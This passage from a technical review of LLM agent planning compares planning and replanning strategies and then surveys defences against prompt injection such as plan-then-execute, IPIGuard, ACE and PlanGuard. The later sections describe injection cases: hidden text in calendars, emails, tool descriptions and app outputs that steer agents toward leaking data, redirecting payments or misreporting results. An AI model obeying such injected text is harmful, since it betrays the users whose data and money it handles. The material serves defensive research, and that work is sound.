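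LLMCompiler was slower than ReAct here but much more successful. With GPT-4, it bought an item that met every requirement in 55.6% of tasks, compared with 35.2% for ReAct, and took 26.7 seconds instead of 19.9. With GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 48.2% of tasks, compared with 19.8%. Kim and colleagues attributed the extra time mainly to the Planner. They found that LLMCompiler looked at all ten items, while ReAct tended to buy before it had learned enough about them.

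Much of this gain probably comes from looking at more items rather than from planning. The explore tool opens every item by design, so the Planner doesn't need to plan a wide search. Testing a ReAct agent with the same tool would have shown how much the plan contributes, but Kim and colleagues report no such test.

Two other agents in the paper's comparison offer a rough indication. LASER, which moves through the store's pages step by step without a plan fixed in advance, succeeded in 50.0% of tasks with GPT-4, closing nearly three quarters of the gap between ReAct and LLMCompiler. LATS, which tries up to 30 different paths before buying, reached 38.0% with GPT-3.5, closing about two thirds of the gap. The comparison is loose because both success rates come from those agents' own papers, and the one for LATS covers only 50 tasks. The plan more clearly helped by making a wide search fast.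 LASER took 72 seconds per task and LATS almost 18 minutes.

### Parallel calls without a separate planner

Developers no longer need a system like LLMCompiler to run independent calls together, because Claude, OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini can all request several calls in one reply. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the model decides how many calls to make, and a developer can limit it to one at a time. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* distinguishes parallel calls from "compositional" ones, which the model makes in sequence.

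In the market-value example, an agent of this kind requests both searches in its first reply, then requests the arithmetic, then writes the answer. With the same assumed times, this takes 7.5 seconds, compared with 11 for the fully step-by-step agent and 6 for LLMCompiler. The agent gets 70% of LLMCompiler's time saving and can still change course after the searches. *W&D*, a 2026 paper on research agents, also notes that the model produces fewer output tokens because it reasons once for the whole batch of calls.

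A full plan still saves model calls when a task has several stages. Kim and colleagues give the example of comparing total healthcare spending in Florida and New York, across the public and private sectors. OpenAI's parallel calling would need one request for the four searches, another for the two sums and a third for the comparison. LLMCompiler plans all three stages in one request.

Researchers have also continued to develop explicit graphs. *GAP* (2025) describes training a model to write dependency graphs, and the model outperformed ReAct on questions that needed several searches. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) covers HeraSys, which applies the idea to many users at once by merging steps their workflows share.

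### Models that write programs to call tools

Anthropic and OpenAI now also let a model write a short program that makes many tool calls in one run. Both call this programmatic tool calling. Anthropic introduced it in November 2025, and OpenAI followed in July 2026 with *GPT‑5.6*.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which employees in a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. An agent that calls tools directly would read more than 2,000 expense items and add them up itself. With programmatic calling, Claude writes Python code that fetches everyone's expenses in parallel, adds them up and compares each total with the person's limit. The code pauses whenever it needs a tool result, and the developer's software sends the result to the code instead of the model. Claude reads only the final list of two or three names.

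Such a program can do more than an LLMCompiler graph because it can contain loops and branches, but it commits the agent only until it ends. The model then reads the output and can call another tool or write another program, so text from an untrusted source can still influence later calls if the program prints it. CaMeL also uses a model-written program, but for security.

The companies report moderate savings that depend heavily on the task. At launch, Anthropic measured a 37% drop in tokens on complex research tasks, from 43,588 to 27,297. Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports 38% fewer billed input tokens on a project-management test with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. In ordinary customer use, requests with 10 to 49 tools typically save 20 to 40%. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test where the agent makes only one or two calls per turn, in sequence,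 the feature raised costs by about 8% and left scores unchanged. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) quotes a customer, the financial research company Rogo, which matched its previous quality with 21% fewer input tokens.

Filtering can also improve results. In Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, Claude wrote code to discard irrelevant search results before reading them. Performance on two web research tests rose by an average of 11%, with 24% fewer input tokens.

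Both companies advise against using programs for everything. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends them when the control flow is predictable and code can condense the results. It recommends direct calls when each result should influence the model's next decision, and by default for actions that change data or need approval.

Independent tests have had more mixed results. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared direct calls with programs on two sets of simulated office work. TheAgentCompany covers jobs at a software company, and APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law. Each cell below shows the result with direct calls, then with programs.

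| Test and model | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | 945,000 → 406,000 | $1.20 → $0.64 | 5.1 → 3.2 | 44.9 → 52.9 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 465,000 → 242,000 | $0.66 → $0.54 | 1.8 → 1.9 | 45.3 → 45.1 |
| APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 397,000 → 337,000 | $0.73 → $0.61 | 3.4 → 3.4 | 41.1 → 40.1 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 328,000 → 256,000 | $0.52 → $0.48 | 2.1 → 2.1 | 39.8 → 37.8 |

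Programs used fewer tokens in all four cases, but costs fell by a smaller percentage in three of them. GPT-5.5 used 48% fewer tokens on TheAgentCompany but cost only 18% less, partly because most of the tokens it no longer read were cheap cached ones. Programs saved time in only one case, since a typical program made just two tool calls, which left little to run in parallel. Programs also failed more often than direct calls. On TheAgentCompany, 65% of the model's calls succeeded with programs, compared with 93% with direct calls. Mak and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to coordinate several calls and handle failures inside a program.

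In tests by Mak and colleagues, giving the model only a command line, where it could run any command, worked best. That raised the score on TheAgentCompany to 69% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 67% with GPT-5.5. They recommend this approach where a company can safely isolate the agent, and recommend programs instead where the company's rules restrict agents to an approved list of tools.

Older models were often too unreliable at writing code for this approach. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks that required choosing the right functions and inputs. Programs matched or beat direct calls for 11 models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with programs, mostly because incorrectly written line breaks crashed their code.

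Programs had a clear advantage when a task needed many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out calls when it had to request more than about 70 directly, but it managed all 100 in a program. Patel and colleagues also found that programs did better by 19 points on chains of 12 or more dependent calls. That result is weaker evidence for planning because the functions were stand-ins that returned no real results. The model had to work out each intermediate value itself, whereas a real plan has to handle values that the model cannot know in advance.

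## Experiments on how often an agent should replan

ReWOO never replans, while ReAct in effect replans after every tool call. Researchers have compared these extremes and some schedules in between, mostly on websites, games and simulated households, where actions can fail or reveal new information.

Some experiments vary how many actions the agent commits to before its next observation. Others let the agent read every observation before it acts and vary only how often it rewrites the prose plan that guides its choices. The two best-known papers, both from 2025, are of the second kind, so their "fixed" plans commit the agent to much less than a ReWOO plan does.

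### Revising a plan on websites

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent built from two language models. The Planner writes an outline. For a request to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the outline has two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The Executor reads the code of the current page and turns each step into clicks and typing. The Planner writes one outline at the start in the static version, and a new one after every action in the dynamic version.

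The main test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a map service, a discussion forum and an online shop. Both parts of the agent used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Planner | Untrained Executor (%) | Trained Executor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 9.85 | 36.97 |
| Untrained, one plan | 14.21 | 23.63 |
| Trained, one plan | 29.63 | 43.63 |
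| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.24 | 53.94 |

With the trained Executor, replanning raised success by 10.3 percentage points, or about 17 tasks. The replanning schedule may not account for the whole gain, because the dynamic Planner also had extra training on examples of replanning and gave the agent a second model call before each action.

The new plans also served as memory. Once the agent found the top contributor's name, the Planner could write it into the next plan.

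The trained Executor's success rate fell from 36.97% with no plan to 23.63% when an untrained Planner guided it. Erdogan and colleagues think that the untrained Planner didn't know the websites well enough and that its plans confused the Executor.

### Planning every step, every few steps or never

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, varied how often an agent replans. Their main test was Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. The model reads a description of its surroundings and picks one action at a time. At set intervals, it writes a new plan before acting, and that plan stays in its context until the next one. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B with no extra training.

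| How often the agent plans | Average score (0 to 1) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

The score for never planning is hard to interpret because that agent had to reply with only an action, without any written reasoning. Comparing the other two agents is more informative. The one that planned at every step wrote more than three times as much as the other and still did slightly worse, so a lack of computation can't explain its lower score.

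Paglieri and colleagues explain this as a balance of costs and benefits. Let $c_t$ be what the agent knows at step $t$, and $V(c_t, p)$ the future reward it can expect if it follows plan $p$. The benefit of replanning is

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_{\text{new}}) - V(c_t, p_{\text{old}})\right],$$

and the agent should replan only when this exceeds

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

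The formula weighs the benefit of a new plan against the tokens and time spent on planning and the harm done by changing course too often. That harm grows with the frequency of planning and shrinks as plans get better. The old plan becomes less useful as the game moves on, so the benefit of replacing it tends to rise. The agents don't calculate any of these quantities, but the formula shows why an intermediate interval could be best.

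A second test gave some direct evidence of $C_{\text{noise}}$. Agents had to find their way through a network of nodes while seeing only those nearby. The agent that planned at every step was the most likely to return to the node it had just left, though agents that never planned also backtracked often.

The best interval depended on the model and the task. In Crafter, Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, got sharply worse the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network test with no plan or with one that it usually wrote only at the start. Planning at every step hurt Gemini in Crafter, partly because the model sometimes confused the markers around a plan with those it uses for internal reasoning.

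### Acting on several steps at once

*As Expected?* has the cleanest test of commitment on current models. It compared agents that chose one action per model call with agents that chose up to five, using the same underlying software. EB-Habitat has household tasks like AlfWorld's but with images, and ScienceWorld simulates science experiments. The models included GPT-5.5 and several from DeepSeek and Qwen. Each cell shows the average score out of 100, then token use relative to one action per call.

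| Test | One action per call | Up to five, unchecked | Up to five, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 88.81 (100%) | 83.58 (57%) | 88.56 (65%) |
| ScienceWorld | 89.37 (100%) | 82.56 (41%) | 88.87 (69%) |
| EB-Habitat | 66.94 (100%) | 56.56 (38%) | 67.77 (71%) |

Committing to several actions without looking at the results lowered performance by 5 to 10 points. The version that checked observations against the model's predictions recovered almost all of this loss. When the two didn't match, the system discarded the remaining actions and had the model generate a new batch.

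The checked agent replans more often than its batch size suggests. In the image-based tests, only about 29% of the observations it checked matched what the model expected. Actions that gather information, such as examining an object, skip the check. After one of these, the system discards any later actions in the batch that would change something, because the model chose them without the new information.

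### Guessing the missing facts

An agent can also plan all the way to its goal by guessing what it hasn't seen. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 100 nine-room mazes. The agent knew which room held a coin but not how the rooms connected. Cautious agents relied only on connections they had observed, while bold agents guessed the whole map, planned a complete route and replanned when a move failed. Some bold agents also received hints, such as that one room was east of another 86% of the time.

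All three kinds of agent solved almost every maze. The table shows averages per maze across DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

| Agent | Model calls | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4.4 | 0.04 |
| Bold, no hints | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Bold, with hints | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Without hints, bold planning saved little more than half a model call per maze and caused nearly three failed attempts. With hints, it saved over 40% of the calls. That saving reflects both the hints and committing early, because the cautious agents never received hints. The hints were also unusually reliable, since Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test mazes.

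Success rates alone would not have shown the main difference here. After a failed move in a maze, the agent can just try again, but a failed step in a laboratory procedure could ruin a sample. Huang and colleagues recommend cautious planning in cases like the laboratory, and bold planning where the agent has good information and can easily undo mistakes.

### A test that favoured complete plans

Models did better when they wrote a complete plan than when they worked step by step in a study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. The study used 50 tasks, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds, and 40 of them had a solution. GPT-4o solved 57.5% of those 40 when asked for a complete plan in a single call, and 77.5% when it reasoned in writing first. It solved only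 40.0% when it worked step by step as a ReAct agent, although it used several times as many tokens. The other three models, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0, also did worse step by step.

This is surprising because a step-by-step agent can always copy the other approach by reading the full task description, writing a complete plan and then carrying it out one action at a time. If reading the description takes $c$ calls and the plan has $n$ actions, this requires $c + n + 1$ calls, including one to submit the result. Every successful plan in the study fitted within the agents' call limit. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore conclude that the agents' own behaviour caused the shortfall, rather than the environment.

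A successful action returned only an acknowledgement, so an agent had to ask to see the current state. Agents asked before only 7.3% of actions. About two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended because the agent tried something impossible, such as picking up a block that had another on top of it.

The rules also suited complete plans, because the task description contained everything the planner needed and nothing changed unexpectedly. One impossible action ended the run, so an agent couldn't learn from an error message and try again. The models were fairly old and lacked the long internal reasoning of current ones. The result is good evidence that acting step by step doesn't guarantee careful monitoring, but weak evidence that fixed plans would work better on a live website.

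### What else changes with the schedule

A new planning schedule usually needs a new prompt, and a model may handle one prompt better than another. In *HiPER* (2026), training reversed which prompt worked better for a small Qwen model on AlfWorld. Before training, switching from a ReAct prompt to a planning prompt reduced success from 8.3% to 2.9%. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the planning prompt was ahead by 13.1 points.

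Planning doesn't always help a trained agent, however. When Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Crafter by reinforcement learning alone, the version that could plan scored lower than the version that couldn't (0.210 against 0.274). Planning helped only when the model had first learned from example games that included plans.

Some planning methods also get more attempts per task than the agents they are compared with. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examined a method that tried about three candidate solutions per task and used a judge to pick the best. When an ordinary ReAct agent was run three times with the same judge, the method's advantage shrank but did not disappear.

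Small differences may be due to chance. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), a study of coding agents, changing the order of the steps in a plan seemed to raise the number of solved problems from 191 to 196. Once the researchers accounted for random variation between runs, the success rate was 38.3% with the original order and 38.0% with the new one.

The unchecked batches in *As Expected?* are the strongest evidence that a fixed sequence can reduce reliability, because the models, tasks and underlying software stayed the same. Reliability also fell in all three tests, which were quite different from one another. But a batch of five actions is much shorter than many complete plans, and household simulations involve many unexpected events that a simple web search doesn't. Otani and colleagues found that full and step-by-step planning were about equally accurate on questions that needed searches.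 No experiment so far has identified a replanning interval that works best for agents in general.

### How fixed plans fail

A planner can wrongly predict what a tool will return. In one *Plan-and-Act* example, the user asked how long it takes to walk from an art museum to a library at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The plan was to choose from a list of results from a map search for "Library at CMU", but the search returned nothing. The Planner then changed the search to "Library near CMU".

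New observations don't always correct a bad guess. In a version of the maze test, the model wrote a formal map for a separate planning program. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put back a connection it had already seen was missing, apparently because of a hint that the connection was likely.

A correct plan can also become outdated when the environment changes. *AEROS* (2026) tested this in a robot simulation by making an alignment step fail 30% of the time. A fixed plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, while replanning after every step succeeded in all 100. The fixed plan's failure rate matches the rate of injected failures, so the size of the gap mostly reflects the rate the researchers chose.

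In other cases, the planner could have foreseen the problem but left out the necessary branch. *As Expected?* gives the example of an agent that planned to put a glass cup in an oven and then switch it on. The oven door was closed, so the first action failed, but the agent went on to the second. A program could have handled this with an instruction to open the door if it was closed. For such problems, branches take less computation than replanning, but they can't help with an event the planner never considered.

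### How constant replanning fails

An agent that reconsiders at every step may drift from its goal. The coding agents in *From Plan to Action* sometimes explored unrelated folders. Regular reminders of the original plan brought them back to the repair and raised success rates.

A plan can change a lot without getting worse. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents rewrote their plans after exploring a website, and the new plans were less like those written by people. For plans in ordinary language, perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, partly because the new plans had too many small steps. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals, probably because the new plans reflected what was on the site.

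Loops are a more obvious failure. Examples include the backtracking in the network test and ReAct's switching between failing tools in the ReWOO experiments. Each step can seem reasonable given the last result even when the sequence makes no progress.

Replanning also becomes slower and its timing less predictable as a task goes on. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a request for a new plan may include the task, recent actions, records of failures and messages from other agents, and that replanning slows as this material builds up. Caching doesn't reduce the work of writing the new plans.

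### Replanning only when something goes wrong

An agent can replan less often by waiting for a trigger instead of using a fixed interval. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that works with a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. In one setting, it replanned twice per run and earned a reward of 1,533, while three other methods replanned 43 to 169 times and earned 1,480 to 1,510.

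Waiting for an error message before replanning is simpler but less effective. *As Expected?* also tested batches that stopped only when the environment reported a failure. They scored 3.7 points lower than the version with expectations on AlfWorld and 5.2 points lower on ScienceWorld. An action can run without an error and still leave the agent in a situation it didn't plan for.

An agent can also start boldly and become cautious after a set number of failures. When Huang and colleagues tried this in the mazes, the switching agents that wrote their own plans had fewer failed attempts than purely bold agents and needed almost as few model calls.

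Paglieri and colleagues found that telling models to plan only when necessary worked poorly, because the models tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on example games and then with reinforcement learning, scored 0.387 in Crafter while choosing when to plan. This was slightly above the untrained 70B model's best score, and the 8B model produced 85% fewer output tokens. Adding a penalty for every token in a plan made the trained agents plan less often and more briefly, but their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to do much of their planning without writing it down.

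## Fixed plans as a defence against prompt injection

Fixing an agent's calls in advance also serves as a defence when an attacker can write some of the observations it receives. In the replanning experiments, observations could be confusing or out of date, but nobody had written them to deceive the agent.

### Why researchers stopped relying on the model

Many defences try to make the model resist injected instructions. A developer can train it to put the user's instructions first, can mark which parts of its input are data, or can have a second model screen tool results for attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that such methods make attacks harder but don't guarantee that they will fail.

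Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as the name box on a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that language models inherently lack a similar separation, which training and labelling try to impose. The NCSC therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. It suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers.

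*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The alternative is to assume that some injections will fool the model and to limit what the agent can do when that happens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They accept that such an agent can't do every kind of task. Asking the user to approve each action is another safeguard, but they warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones.

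### The plan-then-execute pattern

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write the plan for emailing today's schedule to John Doe as follows:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

Text hidden in the calendar can change only the body of the email, which the planner left blank. The pattern protects the choice of tools, the order of the calls, and every input that the planner wrote out in full. It does not protect the inputs left blank or the text of the agent's final answer. This protection also assumes that the planner read nothing untrusted. If the user pastes text from an attacker's web page into the request, any instructions in that text can influence the plan itself.

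If a fixed plan leaves the inputs to its calls blank, to be filled in during execution, that can be enough for a serious attack. Suppose a user asks an assistant to answer an email with the information the sender wants, and the plan is to search the mailbox and send a reply. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text in the email may change what the assistant searches for. The reply then gives the attacker private information, even though the assistant made only the planned calls and replied to the right person.

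A fixed plan also gives weaker protection when its tools are broad than when each tool can do only one narrow thing. An assistant that tidies files might commit to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could still make those commands find sensitive files and move them somewhere public.

How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern in three of their ten case studies. They expect little loss for an email and calendar assistant, because the content of an email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. But a request to tell regular collaborators about a holiday needs a plan that allows for an unknown number of emails. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use the results of one query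 to decide whether it needs another.

Plan-then-execute is one of six patterns in the paper. The strictest, the action-selector, lets the model choose from preset actions but never shows it the results. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as whether a file is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly included. The dual-model pattern has a privileged model that plans and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text. Code-then-execute, the pattern behind CaMeL, has the model write its plan as a program. Context minimisation protects against malicious users by removing the user's prompt before the model writes its reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

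### IPIGuard: a fixed graph with room for extra reading

*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of tool calls, similar to LLMCompiler's, to defend against prompt injection. The planner receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and trusted background information, then writes the graph, marking any input it can't yet know as unknown. A model then works through the graph, using earlier results to fill in the unknown inputs. It can add a call only if the tool reads information without changing anything.

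In one example, a user asks the agent to post employees' hobbies on the company website, using details in Bob's inbox. The agent reads there that Eve's hobby is on her blog, which the planner could not have foreseen. The agent can add a call to open the blog, but it cannot follow any instruction there to send money, because the payment tool changes something and is not in the graph.

These extra calls may be less safe than An and colleagues believe. A request for a web page can carry private information in its address, so an attacker might be able to extract data even through a read-only tool.

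Fixed plans in general have another weakness, which is that an attacker can misuse a call the plan already contains. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan includes a payment, and an attacker who wants a payment only needs to change the amount and the account number.

An and colleagues' remedy is to simulate obeying the attacker. They prompt the model to turn any instructions in the tool results into separate new calls when it fills in unknown inputs. The system never runs these calls but reports to the model that they succeeded. The model then returns to the user's payment and fills in the correct details. The researchers chose this approach because models are trained to follow instructions, so it is hard to make them ignore one reliably.

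The remedy depends on how the model behaves, so it is less dependable than the fixed graph. It also works only against injected instructions. If an attacker replaces the account number on the bill without adding any instructions, the agent may still pay the wrong account.

An and colleagues tested IPIGuard on AgentDojo with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Qwen models. They report that it stopped most attacks on all six with only a small loss of utility. They give exact figures for three models, each doing both the planning and the execution. The attack success rate was 0.16% for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.64% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.75% for GPT-4o. Without attacks, Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, completed only 35% of the tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-4o-mini and 75% for GPT-4o.

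The table shows what each part of IPIGuard contributed with GPT-4o-mini. The attack, the most effective of the four in the study, tells the agent to carry out the injected task before the user's.

| Version | Utility without attack (%) | Utility under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.04 | 49.92 | 27.19 |
| Fixed graph only | 52.58 | 42.13 | 3.18 |
| Fixed graph, extra reading allowed | 64.95 | 52.46 | 4.77 |
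| Fixed graph, fake calls | 51.55 | 49.76 | 0.32 |
| Fixed graph, both | 69.07 | 57.07 | 0.64 |

Fixing the graph provided most of the security. It cut successful attacks from 171 to 20 out of 629, but the agent completed 15 fewer of the 97 user tasks. An and colleagues recovered 12 of those tasks by loosening the plan to allow extra reading. The full version's lead over the undefended agent means little, because it is only one task and the paper elsewhere gives the full version a different score, 67.01%.

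A much simpler defence achieved a large part of the same protection. It restricts the agent to a set of tools chosen from the user's request, without fixing the calls or their order. Under the same attack, its attack success rate was 4.93% and its utility was 55.17%. It used 4,616 input tokens per task, compared with 6,165 for the undefended agent and 14,605 for IPIGuard. IPIGuard also took almost twice as long as the undefended agent. ReWOO saved tokens by planning in advance, but IPIGuard repeatedly calls a model to fill in inputs and look for missing information.

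A better planner can improve IPIGuard at little extra cost, since planning takes only about 20% of its tokens. When o4-mini wrote the plans for GPT-4o-mini, utility under attack rose from 57% to 64%, but utility without attack fell from 69% to 65%. The cost of the whole test rose from $6.73 to $7.99.

All four attacks predate IPIGuard, so the results don't show how well the fake calls would work against an attacker who knows about them.

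### ACE: planning without seeing the installed apps

IPIGuard's planner trusts the tool descriptions, which is risky when outside developers write them. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem on IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each app separately. The user wanted fares from two ride-hailing apps, but text in one app's description made the planner leave out the other app.

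ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, keeps information about installed apps away from the planner, which works only from the user's request and, where necessary, some trusted background. If asked to summarise a file, the planner makes up two abstract apps, one that loads documents and one that summarises text, and writes a short program that uses them. The program may include loops and branches.

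A second stage matches the abstract apps to installed ones. A model evaluates each possible pair separately, so one app's description cannot make another app less likely to be matched.

Software then checks where the program could send data, before any app runs. Each app has a clearance, such as financial, medical or personal, and each value has a label showing which of these categories it may contain. If $L(x_j)$ is the label of input $x_j$ and $L(f)$ is the clearance of app $f$, the program may pass the inputs to the app only if

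$$L(x_1) \cup \cdots \cup L(x_n) \subseteq L(f).$$

The app's output then receives the label $L(f)$, because the app may have used any information it was cleared to see. If a program passes bank details, labelled financial, to an email app with only personal clearance, the check fails and ACE tries a different match or stops. The check also catches indirect leaks, such as a branch that writes a 0 or a 1 depending on a secret value.

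Finally, each app runs in its own container, a sealed-off environment with only the data and permissions it needs.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attack cases, and the attacker's app never ran. In 2,000 trials on Agent Security Bench, the attacker's app ran three times, each time because it suited the user's request and not because of the injection.

The near-perfect scores follow largely from the design, because app outputs never reach the planner. They also measure only whether the attacker's app runs, not whether an app can mislead the user with false data. In a separate test, one ride-hailing app returned instructions to misreport its rival's fare. ACE expected a number, so it rejected this output and still showed the rival's correct fare, but it would have accepted a false number.

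ACE's utility depended heavily on the model. On InjecAgent, it ran the app the user needed in 84% of cases with GPT-4o, 61% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% with Qwen-2.5-72B. Claude's failures were mostly in matching abstract apps to real ones, while Qwen's programs more often failed when they ran. The apps in this test are simple stand-ins, so the scores don't measure whether the agent's answers were correct.

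A more demanding test from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, did check the results. In the first two groups of tasks, the agent types out a word using either one tool repeatedly or 26 tools, one for each letter. In the third, it uses 17 tools to answer questions from a database.

| Models | One typing tool (%) | 26 typing tools (%) | Database (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
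| GPT-4.1 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o with o3-mini | 100 | 80.0 | 66.7 |

The results don't include an undefended agent, so they don't show how much the security measures reduced utility. Matching also becomes expensive when there are many apps, because the system may have to compare every abstract app with every installed one. With GPT-4.1, a request cost about $0.01 with one typing tool and $0.27 with 26.

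ACE handles only single requests, not continuing conversations. Li and colleagues also don't formally prove that the data check catches every leak, because the plans are written in Python, whose behaviour is too complex.

### PlanGuard: using the plan only as a check

A plan can also be used to check the tool calls of an agent that still works step by step. In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) describe an isolated planner that reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and lists the expected calls. The agent reads tool results as usual, but PlanGuard compares each call with the list before letting it run.

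If the tool and its inputs exactly match an entry on the list, PlanGuard allows the call. If the tool isn't on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call. If the tool is on the list but the inputs differ, a second model judges whether the difference fits the user's intention. For example, it might accept "lastweek" in place of "last_week" but reject an attempt to delete a system folder when the user asked to delete a temporary one.

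Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2, and the attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero. The starting rate was unusually high because they had told the agent to obey any command in a tool result, so that the model's own resistance to injection would not hide the defence's effect.

The second model made PlanGuard usable. With exact matching alone, the system wrongly blocked 27% of harmless calls in one group of tasks and 38% in the other. The second model reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%. Gong and Deng report an overall rate of 1.49%, although two groups of equal size would average about 2.1%.

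PlanGuard guarantees less than a fixed sequence does. Its list of approved calls is unordered, so an injection might make the agent skip, repeat or reorder them without breaking a rule. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the planner can predict the payment but not the correct amount or payee. The judging model must then decide whether to allow the payment, and it reads inputs and reasoning from an agent that the attacker may already have influenced. Gong and Deng argue that such an attack would be difficult in practice, but they did not test one.

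PlanGuard also makes the step-by-step agent less flexible, because the agent can respond to a surprising result only with tools that the planner selected in advance.

### Building the pattern with common frameworks

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains how to build plan-then-execute agents with the software frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. It recommends giving the executor only the tools that its current step needs. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the email tool should not be available during the calculation.

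LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of steps. In the guide's example code, the planner names one tool for each step, and the program creates a temporary agent that has only that tool. In CrewAI, a manager agent gives tasks to worker agents, and a task's tool list overrides the worker's own list. If the developer omits the task's list, the worker keeps all its own tools.

AutoGen structures the agents' work as a conversation, so the developer writes a function that chooses which agent sends the next message. It can also run the agents' code in a temporary container, which keeps malicious code away from the rest of the computer. Del Rosario and colleagues consider this isolation essential for any agent that writes and runs code.

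The plan in the LangGraph example fixes less than the calendar plan does. It gives each step a description and a tool, but no fixed inputs. A small ReAct agent carries out each step after reading the results of earlier ones. An injection in those results could change the recipient of an email or make the agent send several emails, but it could not make the agent use a tool assigned to another step.

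Del Rosario and colleagues recommend human approval for actions that are risky or hard to reverse, and expert review of the whole plan when the stakes are highest. They also cite research which found that people were good at catching errors in specific actions, but that involving them in planning did not reliably improve the plans. A wrong plan can persuade even experts when it is confidently worded and well organised.

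For simple tasks, a step-by-step agent may be the better choice. A planning call can use 3,000 to 4,500 tokens, more than some entire step-by-step runs, and the user has to wait for the plan before the agent acts.

The guide's advice on replanning conflicts with its security aims. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that production systems include a replanner that reads the outcomes of earlier steps, but injected text in those outcomes can then influence the new plan. They also suggest an approach without this drawback, which is to write branches into the original plan for likely problems, such as a second tool to try if the first fails.

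## CaMeL: a plan written as a program with labelled data

A fixed plan protects the choice of tool calls, but an attacker can still tamper with the values passed to them. CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", tries to protect both. A planning model writes the plan as a computer program, and the software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published the design in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Some of them had also built AgentDojo.

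### A privileged model and a quarantined one

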